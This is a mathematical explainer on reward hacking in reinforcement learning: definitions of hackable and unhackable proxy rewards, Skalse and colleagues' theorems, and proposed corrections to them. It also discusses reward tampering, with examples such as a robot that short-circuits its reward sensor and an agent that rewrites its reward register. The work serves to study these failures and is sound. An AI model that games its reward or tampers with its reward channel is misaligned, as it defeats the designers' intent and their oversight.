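| attic, kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| all three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Under [1, 1.5, 2], the true return rises with every row and the proxy return never falls, so the pair is unhackable. The proxy is also a simplification, because the true reward has no ties that the proxy could break. Under [1, 1.5, 3], the kitchen is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen, so the pair is hackable.

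If the attic's true value is 1 and the bedroom's is 1.5, the room-counting proxy is unhackable as long as the kitchen's true value is between 0.5 and 2.5. Above 2.5, the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, and below 0.5, the bedroom alone is worth more than the attic and kitchen together. The designer must therefore already have a fair idea of what the rooms are worth to know that the proxy is safe.

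Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that overlooking details is fine if together they matter less than any one of the details kept. The rule works only if differences in value between rooms also count as details. For example, the true reward for the attic, bedroom and kitchen might be [1, 1.5, 0.7] and the proxy [1, 1.5, 0]. The kitchen is the least valuable room, but leaving it out makes the pair hackable because it is worth more than the 0.5 that separates the bedroom from the attic. The proxy ranks the bedroom alone above the attic and kitchen together, although the true return is 1.5 for the bedroom and 1.7 for the other two.

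They found no simple rule that avoids the need to compare every set of rooms with every other set. Three rooms require 28 comparisons, and ten rooms require more than half a million.

A designer also can't tie only the policies that seem interchangeable. Suppose it doesn't matter whether the robot cleans the attic as long as the other two rooms are clean. The only way to tie those two policies is to set the attic's reward to zero, but then the attic doesn't matter in any other case either. Skalse and colleagues picture the eight policies as the corners of a cube, which this change flattens into a square. The flattened function [0, 2, 4] is a simplification of the true reward [1, 2, 4], but [0, 1, 1] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], because it ranks cleaning only the kitchen above cleaning only the attic, which the true reward ties.

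### Is it enough to compare the best policies?

A designer might object that the ranking of bad policies doesn't matter if the agent ends up with a good one. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) defines alignment by the policy the robot follows. A robot is exactly aligned with a human if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function from every state. The paper's goal is a short "driver's test" that a person could use to check whether a robot shares their values. If a robot always follows a policy that is optimal under its own reward function, it is exactly aligned when every such policy is also optimal under the human's.

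By this test, functions C and D in the table for the two-state world are perfectly aligned, since π10 is the only optimal policy under both. But C orders the policies π00 < π01 < π11 < π10, and D swaps the lowest two, so the two functions are hackable. If C is the true reward and D the proxy, switching from π01 to π00 raises the proxy return from −1 to 0 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.

The reverse can also happen. Let A be the true reward and B the proxy. They are unhackable on the four deterministic policies, but π10, which ties with π11 as optimal under B, has a return of 2 under A, below the optimum of 2.5. A learner that optimised B perfectly might settle on either policy. Brown and colleagues reject such a proxy because one of its optimal policies is not optimal for the human. Their extreme example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the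 right one. This reward is also unhackable with every true reward, so unhackability does not limit how far an agent's true return can fall below the optimum.

Neither test implies the other, as Skalse and colleagues note. They chose to compare whole orderings of policies because training often stops short of the optimum. In many known examples of reward hacking, the policy is not optimal even for the proxy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for learning rewards from human feedback, lists several reasons why an agent may fall short even with a correct reward function: training may stall early because of badly chosen settings, rewards may be too sparse, or the agent may explore too little.

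More training doesn't remove the problem, because performance may improve in jumps. Skalse and colleagues mention Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated running robot. A later agent learned to turn cartwheels, and exceeded previous results by so much that it broke the simulator. Anyone who had checked the proxy only against earlier agents' behaviour would not have considered cartwheels. An unhackable proxy would cover the policies that training reaches unexpectedly as well as those where it gets stuck.

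There is still a good case for judging a proxy by its optimal policies. C and D disagree only about the two worst policies, both far below π10, and it seems harsh to reject D as a proxy for C for that. A more capable learner will soon leave such policies behind, so how the proxy ranks them matters less. The test is also easier to apply. Brown and colleagues prove that a person can verify exact alignment efficiently if the robot optimises some reward function and both that function and the person's are weighted sums of the same known features.

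Two reward functions can agree on the best policy and still rank the others differently. In the last section, π11 fell from second place to last while π10 stayed first. Unless we know that training will reach the exact optimum, a definition of gaming also has to consider how the reward functions rank some of the suboptimal policies.

It is harder to decide how much of the policy ordering should count. One compromise is to compare only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, but Skalse and colleagues show that their impossibility result for stochastic policies still holds under this restriction. *STARC* (2023) uses the whole ordering. It proposes a family of distances between reward functions, under which two functions are at distance zero exactly when they order all policies alike. These distances also give an upper bound on how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the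 wrong function, even perfectly.

### Gaming, hacking and tampering

The terms in this literature overlap. The workshop version of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), uses "gameable" and "ungameable" where the conference version uses "hackable" and "unhackable", but the definitions are otherwise the same. The conference's web page for the paper has "gaming" in the title and "hacking" in the abstract.

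"Reward hacking" used to have a narrower meaning. According to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), earlier work had mainly considered agents that seize control of their own reward signal, which was called wireheading, self-delusion or reward hacking. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses "reward hacking" for any exploitation of loopholes in the process that determines the reward, and divides it into reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, as the boat did. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by changing the code or the register that holds the signal. The workshop paper by Skalse and colleagues mentions this broader use of "hacking" in a footnote, which may be why they first chose "gaming".

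The 2017 paper had already put both kinds of failure into one model. A corrupt-reward Markov decision process has a true reward function and a corruption function, which determines what reward the agent observes in each state:

observed reward in s = Cₛ(true reward in s)

In the boat example, the observed and true rewards agree almost everywhere, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. The same model covers a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. It also covers an agent that hijacks its reward channel, which in this model means reaching states where the observed and true rewards are far apart.

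Everitt and colleagues note that one could equally define the model by giving the two reward functions directly. It then has the same form as a true reward and a proxy in one environment, so the definition of hackability applies unchanged. For example, if the robot stops cleaning and steps into the shower, its observed return rises and its true return falls.

The model also shows why nobody can judge a proxy by looking at it alone. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and nothing is known about the corruption. If a true reward R is consistent with the agent's observations, so is 1 − R, under a different corruption function. The agent sees the same rewards in both cases and so behaves the same way, but the two true rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

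Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two failures again. They study only agents that influence the reward process and explicitly exclude gaming. Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction imprecise and treat tampering as a special case of hacking. If the state description records the effects of tampering, such as whether the sensor is wet or what the register contains, a reward function could in principle penalise every form of it. An agent that tampers is then gaming a reward function that failed to penalise tampering.

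This argument depends on how much the state includes. For an agent operating in the real world, Everitt and colleagues suggest defining the state as the physical state of the entire universe. Any tampering is then part of the state, so the mathematics no longer captures the distinction.

It still helps in choosing a remedy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes a defence against tampering in which the agent plans ahead and evaluates each possible future with its current reward function. The agent then has no incentive to rewrite the function, because doing so would not raise a future's score under the current one. This defence would not have stopped the boat from circling in the lagoon, because its current reward function already gave circling the highest score.

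## Why does almost no proxy pass once policies may randomise?

The proxies that have passed the test so far did so only on deterministic policies. On the cleaning robot's eight deterministic policies, the true reward [1, 1, 1] and the proxy [1, 1, 0], which leaves out the kitchen, are unhackable. Suppose the robot may also toss a coin. If it cleans only the attic on heads and does nothing on tails, its expected return is 0.5 under both functions. If it always cleans only the kitchen, its proxy return is 0 and its true return is 1. Switching from the kitchen policy to the coin policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one, so the two functions are hackable once the robot can randomise.

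Without the coin, the proxy return could rise only by a whole room at a time, which was enough to make up for a neglected kitchen. With the coin, it can rise by an arbitrarily small amount, while neglecting the kitchen still lowers the true return by 1. The coin needn't be fair, because any probability strictly between 0 and 1 of cleaning the attic gives the same reversal.

The room-counting proxy [1, 1, 1] fails in the same way. It was unhackable with the true reward [1, 1.5, 2] on the eight policies. But a robot that always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom with probability 1/2 has a proxy return of 1.5 and a true return of 1.75, while one that cleans only the kitchen has a lower proxy return of 1 and a higher true return of 2.

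Mixing policies can make two nontrivial reward functions hackable whenever one ties two policies that the other separates. Suppose the proxy ties policies A and B, and the true reward ranks B higher. Because the proxy is nontrivial, some policy C has a different proxy return from theirs. If C's is higher, a mixture of A with a small enough chance of C ranks above B under the proxy but below B under the true reward. If C's is lower, a mixture of B with a small enough chance of C ranks below A under the proxy but above A under the true reward. Two reward functions that aren't equivalent either rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, which already makes them hackable, or differ on whether some pair is tied. They are therefore hackable if neither is trivial and the policy set contains the mixtures.

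### The theorem

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result, which covers sets that contain only some of the mixtures. It uses the notion of an open set of policies. A set is open if one can change the action probabilities of any policy in it slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. The probabilities in each state must of course still add up to 1. Their Theorem 1 then reads:

In any environment, if a policy set contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on that policy set are equivalent on it.

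The set of all stationary policies contains an open set, namely the policies that give every action a positive probability in every state. The full set isn't open, because a deterministic policy gives some actions probability 0, which can't be lowered. Containing an open set is enough, so a proxy passes on the full set only if it is trivial, the true reward is trivial, or the two rank every policy identically. Skalse and colleagues write in their abstract that one of the two functions must be constant, which leaves out the equivalent pairs that the theorem allows.

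Simplification is a special case of unhackability, so the theorem also rules out every non-trivial simplification on such a set. The theorem holds for any transition function, so a designer can't avoid this result by changing the environment.

In the two-state world, a non-trivial proxy passes only if its arrow points in exactly the same direction as the true reward's arrow. A proxy whose direction was picked at random would have zero probability of passing. Even a small difference in direction makes a proxy fail. For example, if the true reward gives 4 for moving from state 0 to state 1 and 1 for staying in state 1, a proxy that differs only in giving 1.001 for staying has an arrow at a slightly different angle, so the two functions are hackable.

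### Leaving out one term

A larger error makes the reversal easier to see. Suppose the true reward is [[0, 4], [0, 1]], function C from the last section, and the proxy is [[0, 4], [0, 0]]. The proxy omits the smaller of the two rewards, the one for staying in state 1. If x is F(1,1) and y is F(0,1), the two coordinates in the picture, then the true return is x + 4y and the proxy return is 4y.

| Policy | x | y | True return | Proxy return |
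|---|---|---|---|---|
| π00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π' | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| π01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| π11 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| π10 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The proxy ranks the four deterministic policies in the same order as the true reward, except that it ties π00 with π01. Both rewards have the same best policy, and the proxy is a simplification of the true reward on this set.

The policy π' always takes action 0 in state 1. In state 0 it takes action 1 with probability 2/29 and otherwise stays. To find its visit counts, note that the agent is in state 1 only if it starts there or has just moved there, so its discounted time in state 1 is 0.5 + 0.5y. The total is 2, which leaves 1.5 − 0.5y for state 0. A fraction 2/29 of that time goes to moving, so

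y = (2/29) · (1.5 − 0.5y)

and y = 0.1. This policy spends most of its time in state 0 and now and then steps over to state 1 and straight back. By comparison, π01 stays where it starts, and half the time that means collecting the omitted reward for ever. The proxy ranks π' above π01, by 0.4 to 0, but the true reward ranks π01 above π', by 1 to 0.4.

Any probability between 0 and 2/11, not just 2/29, gives a policy that ranks above π01 under the proxy and below it under the true reward. An agent that began at π01 and followed the proxy to π' would lose more than half its true return. If training then continued to π10, the agent would reach the true optimum, so the harm from the reversal depends on where training stops.

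### Mixing the best policy with the worst

Skalse and colleagues give a short proof for non-stationary policies that uses mixtures of just two policies. Suppose two non-trivial reward functions R₁ and R₂ are unhackable on the set of all non-stationary policies. Then some policy π* is optimal under both. To find it, take the policies that are optimal under R₁ and pick one with the highest return under R₂. Any policy with a higher return under R₂ would have a lower return under R₁, since otherwise it would have been among the candidates, and the pair would then be hackable. Similarly, some policy π⊥ is the worst under both.

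Let π_λ be the policy that chooses once, at the start, to play π* with probability λ or π⊥ with probability 1 − λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the return of π_λ rises steadily from the lowest possible value to the highest under both R₁ and R₂. So every policy π has the same return as exactly one mixture under R₁, say π_α, and exactly one under R₂, say π_β.

If α and β differ, take the mixture halfway between them, with δ = (α + β)/2. Suppose α is the smaller. Then

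J₁(π) = J₁(π_α) < J₁(π_δ) and J₂(π) = J₂(π_β) > J₂(π_δ)

so π and π_δ form a reversed pair. If β is the smaller, both inequalities turn round. Unhackability therefore requires α = β for every policy. Both functions then place every policy at the same mark on the ruler, which means they are equivalent.

In the example with the omitted term, the shared best policy is π10 and the shared worst is π00. The true return of π01 is 1, a quarter of the way from 0 to 4, so α = 0.25. Its proxy return is 0, so β = 0. Any mixture with λ strictly between 0 and 0.25 forms a reversed pair with π01. The mixture with λ = 0.1 plays π10 with probability 0.1 and π00 with probability 0.9, which gives visit counts of (0, 0.1). The stationary policy π' has the same counts, so it and the mixture each have a return of 0.4 under both functions.

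When rewards are discounted, this argument can be extended to the set of all stationary policies. Skalse and colleagues say that it doesn't apply to stationary policies because a mixture is typically not stationary, which is true of the argument as it stands. But according to *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018), every policy has a stationary policy with the same visit counts when rewards are discounted. Each mixture can therefore be replaced by its stationary counterpart, just as π' replaces the mixture above, without changing any return.

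This argument is not enough for smaller sets of policies. One example is the set of policies that, in each state, choose some action with a probability of at least 0.9. Both π00 and π11 belong to this set, but the stationary counterpart of their even mixture does not, because it stays in its current state with a probability of only 0.75. If π00 is the worst policy and π11 the best, the set therefore lacks some of the intermediate policies against which the argument measures the others.

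### The proof for stationary policies

The proof of Theorem 1 first represents policies by their visit counts instead of their action probabilities, because returns are linear in the counts but not in the probabilities. It then proves the result for a small region of policies and extends it to the rest of the set.

Every policy in an open set gives every action a positive probability, so it spends some time in every state. Its visit counts therefore determine its action probabilities, so no two policies in the set have the same counts. The counts also vary continuously with the probabilities, and the space of policies and the space of visit counts both have |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. A theorem of topology called invariance of domain states that a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension sends open sets to open sets, so the visit counts of the policies in the set also form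 an open set.

For any point in this patch of visit counts, the policies with the same return under R₁ lie on a flat surface through the point, which is a line in the two-state world and a hyperplane in general. R₂ also has a level surface through the point. If the two surfaces differ, they cross and divide the neighbourhood of the point into four wedges. Both returns rise in one wedge and fall in another, while in the other two, one return rises and the other falls. The patch is open, so it contains part of every wedge, and any policy in these last two wedges forms a reversed pair with the policy at the point. These wedges get narrower as the surfaces come closer together, but they disappear only when the surfaces coincide.

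For example, the policy that chooses both actions with probability 0.5 in each state lies at (0.5, 0.5). With the omitted term included, its true return is 2.5 and its proxy return is 2. The point (0.4, 0.51) lies in a wedge of disagreement, with a true return of 2.44 and a proxy return of 2.04. Its policy takes action 1 with probability about 0.49 in state 0 and about 0.42 in state 1. This policy is slightly less likely to move from state 0, but it returns there more often and so has more chances to move. Both policies are close to choosing uniformly at random, yet the true reward ranks the first higher and the proxy ranks the second higher.

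So if the functions are unhackable, their level surfaces must coincide inside the patch. It remains to show that they agree about ties everywhere else. Take any two policies in the whole set that tie under R₁, however far they are from the patch, and let f and f' be their visit counts. Choose a point f̂ in the patch and shrink the triangle formed by the three points towards f̂:

f̃ = f̂ + δ · (f − f̂) and f̃' = f̂ + δ · (f' − f̂)

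For a small enough δ, both new points lie in the patch. Shrinking multiplies every difference in return by δ, so f̃ and f̃' still tie under R₁. They lie on the same level surface of R₁, which is also a level surface of R₂, so they tie under R₂. Their difference in return under R₂ is δ times that of the original two policies, so the original policies also tie under R₂. The same argument works with R₁ and R₂ swapped. The two functions therefore have the same ties, and since they never reverse a strict preference, they rank all policies in the set the same way.

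One can also read the last step backwards. The proxy ties π00 and π01, two of the worst policies, but the true reward separates them by 1. Shrinking towards (0.5, 0.5) with δ = 0.1 gives the points (0.45, 0.45) and (0.55, 0.45). The proxy return is 1.8 at both, and the true returns are 2.25 and 2.35. The same disagreement, a tenth as large, therefore appears between policies in the middle of the picture, where we can move them slightly in any direction to turn the tie into a reversal.

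*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* arrives at the same theorem by comparing the gradients of the two returns.

### Why tanh and ReLU escape

The size of the policy set can't be the whole explanation, because tanh and ReLU never reverse each other's rankings even though there are infinitely many numbers to rank. Linearity makes the difference. ReLU has a bend, so it can be flat below zero and rise above it. A linear function has no bend, so if it is flat along a direction in one place, it is flat along that direction everywhere.

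A proxy reward that fails to distinguish between bad policies that differ in some way must therefore also fail to distinguish between good policies that differ in the same way. For example, the proxy that leaves out the reward for staying in state 1 leaves it out for every policy, good or bad.

The proxy and the true reward can still agree on the order of single states, apart from ties, as tanh and ReLU agree on the order of numbers. This is one reason the problem is easy to overlook. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a corridor in which the agent can go left, go right or stay still. The true reward follows a bell curve along the corridor, and the proxy is a step function, high near the peak and low elsewhere. Suppose the true rewards at three neighbouring places are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 1. An agent in the middle place can stay there, for a true reward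 of 0.3 and a proxy reward of 1, or it can go left or right with equal probability, for an expected reward of 0.5 under both functions. Moving is therefore better under the true reward but worse under the proxy, even though the proxy never ranks two places in the wrong order. This happens because averages depend on how large the differences between rewards are, as well as on their order.

The theorem need not hold for an objective that isn't linear in the visit counts. Suppose one ranks policies by the larger of their true return and 2. In the example with the omitted term, this ties π00, π01 and every other policy with a true return of at most 2, and ranks the rest as the true reward does. It never reverses a preference, even among stochastic policies, and it is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. By the theorem, no Markov reward can produce this ranking. The ranking doesn't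 help a designer in practice, because computing it requires the true return.

### Good, predictable and familiar policies

Almost no proxy passes even if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, the kinds a competent learner might be expected to end up with after training. Skalse and colleagues call a policy ε-suboptimal if its return is within ε of the optimum, and δ-deterministic if in every state it gives some action a probability of at least δ. For any ε above 0 and any δ below 1, any unhackable pair of non-trivial reward functions is still equivalent on each of these sets.

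Both results follow from Theorem 1, because both sets contain an open set. If an optimal deterministic policy is changed to choose at random with some small probability, every action has a positive probability and the return hardly changes. One can then adjust all the probabilities slightly in any direction and still be within ε of the optimum. The same construction works for nearly deterministic policies, although the published proof contains a slip. Skalse and colleagues let the policy choose at random with a probability between δ and 1. With two actions and δ = 0.9, the favoured action would then have a probability of at most 0.55. The proof works if the probability of choosing at random instead lies between 0 and 1 − δ.

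The theorem also covers policies near one the designers trust. If training may change each of the trusted policy's action probabilities by at most 0.01, the permitted policies still contain an open set.

The example with the omitted term shows all three cases at once. The policy π10 is the only optimal policy under both the true reward and the proxy. Compare two policies that differ from it by an occasional lapse:

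| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| π10 | 4 | 4 |
| as π10, but stays in state 0 with probability 1/67 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| as π10, but stays in state 1 with probability 1/17 | 3.98 | 3.92 |

Both policies with lapses are within 0.1 of the optimum under both functions, and in each state both take one action with a probability above 0.9. But the proxy ranks the first above the second, and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. This happens because staying in state 1 earns the omitted reward, so the proxy overstates the loss from a lapse there. Halving both policies' distance from π10 in the picture halves all the gaps and keeps the reversal. This can be repeated indefinitely, so no positive ε is small enough to exclude every reversed pair.

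The reversal in the table lowers the true reward by 0.02 out of a possible 4, which few designers would worry about. The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but it sets no minimum on the loss. Here the two reward functions share their optimum, and a learner that is nearly optimal under the proxy is also nearly optimal under the true reward. If the optima were far apart, every policy that is nearly optimal under the proxy could be poor under the true reward.

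### Where the theorem stops

Skalse and colleagues prove their results for finitely many states and actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the same restriction and leaves continuous and partially observable problems to later work. For the set of all policies, the restriction seems avoidable as long as rewards are bounded. The result about stationary counterparts in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* also holds for continuous states, and mixing in a small chance of a third policy can break a tie regardless of how many states there are. The version for open sets is harder to extend because it relies on invariance of domain, a theorem about finite-dimensional spaces.

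Replacing mixtures with stationary policies depends on discounting. Without it, visit counts can be infinite, and *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) shows that some policies then have expected visit counts that no stationary policy can match. One example chooses between two actions with equal probability on the first step and takes the first action on every later step. On average, it takes the second action 0.5 times in total. A stationary policy gives the second action the same probability at every step, so it takes that action either never or, on average, infinitely often.

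The theorem also assumes Markov rewards, but it can still cover rewards that depend on a finite memory of earlier events, such as whether the boat has passed a certain buoy. Adding this memory to the state makes the reward Markov, and the theorem then applies as long as the policy may use the memory too.

The requirement of an open set is probably the most important limit in practice. Roughly, the policy set must have some volume, and many infinite sets have none. Skalse and colleagues describe two such sets, one that allows a simplification and one that doesn't, and note that their account of infinite sets is incomplete. The two-state world has a version of each. The first consists of π10 and all the policies on the bottom side of the quadrilateral, which never take action 1 in state 0. The proxy with the omitted term gives every policy on that side a return of 0, while their true returns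 range from 0 to 1, and both functions give π10 a return of 4. The proxy is therefore a simplification on this infinite set. Adding the left side, which runs from π00 to π10, gives a set that still has no volume, but the proxy is not a simplification on it because it includes π', which forms a reversed pair with π01.

A set of policies also has no volume when the policies have too few adjustable parameters. In a problem with a million states and four actions, policies have three million dimensions, so a neural network with a million weights can't cover an open set of them. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to the set of policies that such a network can represent. For agents that act on images, the number of possible inputs is usually far larger than a million.

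That doesn't make a proxy safe on such a set. Suppose the agent in the two-state world can't tell the two states apart and must take action 1 with the same probability θ in both. Its policies form a curve from π00 to π11, with x = θ(0.5 + θ) and y = θ(1.5 − θ). With the omitted term, the returns are

true: 6.5θ − 3θ² and proxy: 6θ − 4θ²

The true return rises to 3.5 at θ = 1. The proxy return peaks at 2.25 when θ = 0.75, then falls to 2 at θ = 1. An agent that optimised the proxy perfectly would therefore settle at θ = 0.75, with a true return of about 3.19. On the full set of policies, optimising the same proxy perfectly leads to the true optimum. Restricting the policies to a single parameter means the theorem no longer applies, but it also excludes π10 and leaves the two reward functions with different best policies.

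## What changes when only finitely many policies count?

The argument about stochastic policies relies on small changes to a policy. A finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment, has a smallest gap between different returns. A proxy can therefore be somewhat wrong without reversing the order of any two policies.

### A partner for every reward function

Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable pairs exist for such sets, a result they call surprising. Their Theorem 2 reads:

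If a finite set of policies includes at least two with different visit counts, then for any reward function R₁ there is a non-trivial reward function R₂ that is unhackable with respect to R₁ but not equivalent to it. This holds in any environment.

The proof uses a continuous path of reward functions from R₁ to −R₁, which reverses every strict preference. Returns also change continuously along the path, so a strict preference must become a tie before it can reverse. R₂ is the first reward function on the path where this happens. No preference has reversed yet, so R₁ and R₂ are unhackable. The two reward functions aren't equivalent, because R₂ gives the same return to two policies that R₁ ranks differently. The path must also avoid trivial reward functions, since otherwise R₂ might give every policy the same return.

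In the two-state world, this means turning the arrow. Function C, [[0, 4], [0, 1]], ranks the deterministic policies π00 < π01 < π11 < π10. If its arrow turns anticlockwise from (1, 4), π00 and π01 tie first, when the arrow reaches the direction of [[0, 4], [0, 0]], the proxy that omits the reward for staying in state 1. If it turns clockwise, π10 and π11 tie first, when it reaches the direction of function B, [[0, 3], [0, 1]]. The rankings at these two ties are the only ones on the four deterministic policies that are non-trivial, different from C's and unhackable with respect to it.

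A proxy that gives reward 1 for staying in state 1 and reward m for moving there ranks the four policies exactly as C does when m is above 3. At m = 3 it ties π10 and π11, and below 3 it reverses their order. So only m = 3 makes the proxy unhackable without making it equivalent to C.

There are more partners if the true reward already has ties. Suppose the cleaning robot's true reward is [1, 1, 1] and we gradually lower the kitchen's reward. The tie between the attic and the kitchen breaks at once, which the definition allows. No strict preference becomes a tie until the kitchen's reward reaches 0, when cleaning only the kitchen ties with cleaning nothing. So [1, 1, 0] and every reward function in between, such as [1, 1, 0.5], are unhackable partners of [1, 1, 1].

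### The correction of 2026

Theorem 2 fails for a set of only two policies, such as π10 and π11. A reward function is trivial on this set if it ties the two policies, so any two non-trivial reward functions rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders. This rules out the third possibility that the theorem guarantees.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* pointed out this gap in May 2026. It proves that the theorem fails in the same way whenever all the policies' visit counts lie on one line. The return then steadily rises, steadily falls, or stays constant along the line, so a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, reverse that order, or tie them all. For example, suppose an agent tosses a weighted coin at the start to choose between π00 and π11, and the probability of π11 can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Any reward function that ties two of these eleven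 policies ties all of them.

The corrected theorem requires that the visit counts not lie on one line. With that condition, the rest of the proof works as before. The paper finds no similar guarantee for errors in the transition function.

The original proof went wrong in counting dimensions. A reward function is trivial on π10 and π11 if their returns are equal:

R(0,1) + R(1,0) = 0.5 · R(0,1) + 1.5 · R(1,1)

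This is one equation in four unknowns, so the trivial functions form a three-dimensional space. That space divides the four-dimensional space of reward functions in two, with R₁ on one side and −R₁ on the other, so every path between them crosses it. Skalse and colleagues counted one equation per policy, each setting the return equal to a common value c. But c can be any number, so the space of trivial functions has one more dimension than that count implies. Three policies that aren't on a line give two independent equations, and the trivial functions then have too few dimensions to separate R₁ from −R₁.

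*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the oversight minor, which is true for the set of all deterministic policies. The visit counts of these policies span |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, so they lie on a line only if there is one state with two actions. The correction matters more for small sets of policies, such as the current version of a system and a proposed replacement. Any non-trivial proxy ranks those two versions either correctly or in reverse.

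The smallest set that the corrected theorem covers has three policies, such as one for pulling each of three levers. Skalse and colleagues diagram all thirteen rankings of three such policies, including those with ties, and connect the unhackable pairs. The ranking a < b < c forms an unhackable pair with two other non-trivial rankings, a = b < c and a < b = c. Either pair of neighbours can tie because the three returns can vary independently. The returns of the four deterministic policies in the two-state world are less free to vary, because the policies' points lie in a plane.

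### Which policies can tie?

Each strict ranking in the two-state world belongs to a sector of the circle. A simplification must lie on one of the sector's two boundaries, so exactly two of a ranking's three pairs of adjacent policies can tie. The table shows which two for the six rankings that put π00 below π11. Reversing a ranking swaps its bottom and top pairs.

| Ranking, worst to best | Bottom pair can tie | Middle pair can tie | Top pair can tie |
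|---|---|---|---|
| π10 < π00 < π11 < π01 | no | yes | yes |
| π10 < π00 < π01 < π11 | yes | no | yes |
| π00 < π10 < π01 < π11 | yes | yes | no |
| π00 < π01 < π10 < π11 | no | yes | yes |
| π00 < π01 < π11 < π10 | yes | no | yes |
| π01 < π00 < π11 < π10 | yes | yes | no |

Function C has the fifth ranking, whose middle pair is π01 and π11. The equation that all returns satisfy, 2 · J(π00) + 2 · J(π11) = 3 · J(π01) + J(π10), shows why these two can't tie. If both have return v, the equation becomes

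2 · J(π00) = v + J(π10)

so π00 lies halfway between v and the return of π10. It can't be the worst policy while π10 is the best, unless all four tie. A designer who considers π01 and π11 about equally good therefore can't use a proxy that ignores the difference between them and keeps the rest of the ranking.

### A test for simplifications

Theorem 2 guarantees an unhackable partner, but the partner may break ties that the true reward has. A simplification must keep them all, which is harder. Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues gives a test for whether a reward function has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set of policies:

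1. Group the policies so that those with the same return are together.
2. In each group, pick one policy and subtract its visit counts from those of every policy in the group.
3. Count how many of the resulting differences, taken from all groups together, are linearly independent. Call this number k.
4. Let d be the dimension of the visit counts of the whole set. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if k ≤ d − 2.

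A simplification's return must not change along any of the k independent differences, so the reward functions that keep all the existing ties form a space of d − k dimensions. If that space has one dimension, every function in it is a multiple of R₁ and gives the same ranking, the reverse ranking or a tie between all policies. If it has at least two, one can rotate R₁ towards −R₁ within the space, which keeps the existing ties, and stop when a new tie appears.

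The explanation is sound, but the theorem defines d as the number of linearly independent visit-count vectors, which makes d too large by one. No published source seems to point out this error, though it can be checked by hand in the two-state world.

The reward function [[0, 4], [0, 0]] produces the ranking π00 = π01 < π11 < π10. Only π00 and π01 share a group, and their visit counts differ by (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 1), so k = 1. Any three of the four visit-count vectors given earlier are linearly independent, and the fourth is a combination of them, so d = 3 by the published definition. Since 1 ≤ 3 − 2, a further simplification should exist according to the test. But any simplification must keep the tie between π00 and π01, so its arrow must be vertical. An upward arrow leaves the ranking unchanged, a downward arrow reverses it, and an arrow of zero length makes all four policies tie. So there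 is no further non-trivial simplification, and the list that Skalse and colleagues computed for this world contains none.

The test gives the right answer if d counts independent differences between visit counts. The differences from π00 to the other three policies lie in the plane of the picture, so d = 2 and the condition becomes 1 ≤ 0, which is false. The second step subtracts a reference policy within each group, and the whole set needs the same subtraction.

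This mistake resembles the one in Theorem 2. The proof of Theorem 3 assumes that a reward function is trivial only if its vector is zero, which is true if d counts differences. If d counts whole visit-count vectors, a reward of 1 for everything has a non-zero vector but is still trivial, because it gives every policy in the two-state world a return of 2. The path from [[0, 4], [0, 0]] to its negative can avoid zero by going through this constant reward, where all four policies tie.

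The published d is always one too high, because every policy's visit counts add up to the same positive number, 1/(1 − γ). The published test is therefore right whenever it finds no simplification. It is wrong only when k is two less than the published d, as in the example.

A corollary has the same problem. It states that a reward function has a non-trivial simplification if it assigns a different return to each policy in a finite set of at least two. But with only two policies, the only simplification is trivial. The corollary holds if the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line, which is the same condition that repairs Theorem 2.

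There seems to be no published correction of Theorem 3 or its corollary. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects only Theorem 2. Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), restates the result for the set of all policies and leaves out the finite sets.

### How far can one simplify?

The cleaning robot example shows how the corrected test works when there is more scope to simplify. Each policy is described by the rooms it cleans, so the eight policies are the corners of a cube and d = 3. Every reward function must be a sum over rooms.

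With the reward [1, 2, 4], all eight policies have different returns, so k = 0 and a simplification exists. One is [0, 2, 4], which gives no reward for cleaning the attic. It creates four tied pairs, but the two policies in each pair differ only in whether the robot cleans the attic, so k = 1. Since 1 ≤ 3 − 2, this reward can be simplified again, for example to [0, 0, 4], which rewards only cleaning the kitchen. Now k = 2, and the only simplification left is the trivial one.

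Skalse and colleagues give a similar example in which there are several equally good ways around an obstacle, and policies can do various things afterwards. The same difference between two routes then appears in several groups of tied policies, but it counts only once. A reward function is hard to simplify when its ties involve many different kinds of behaviour.

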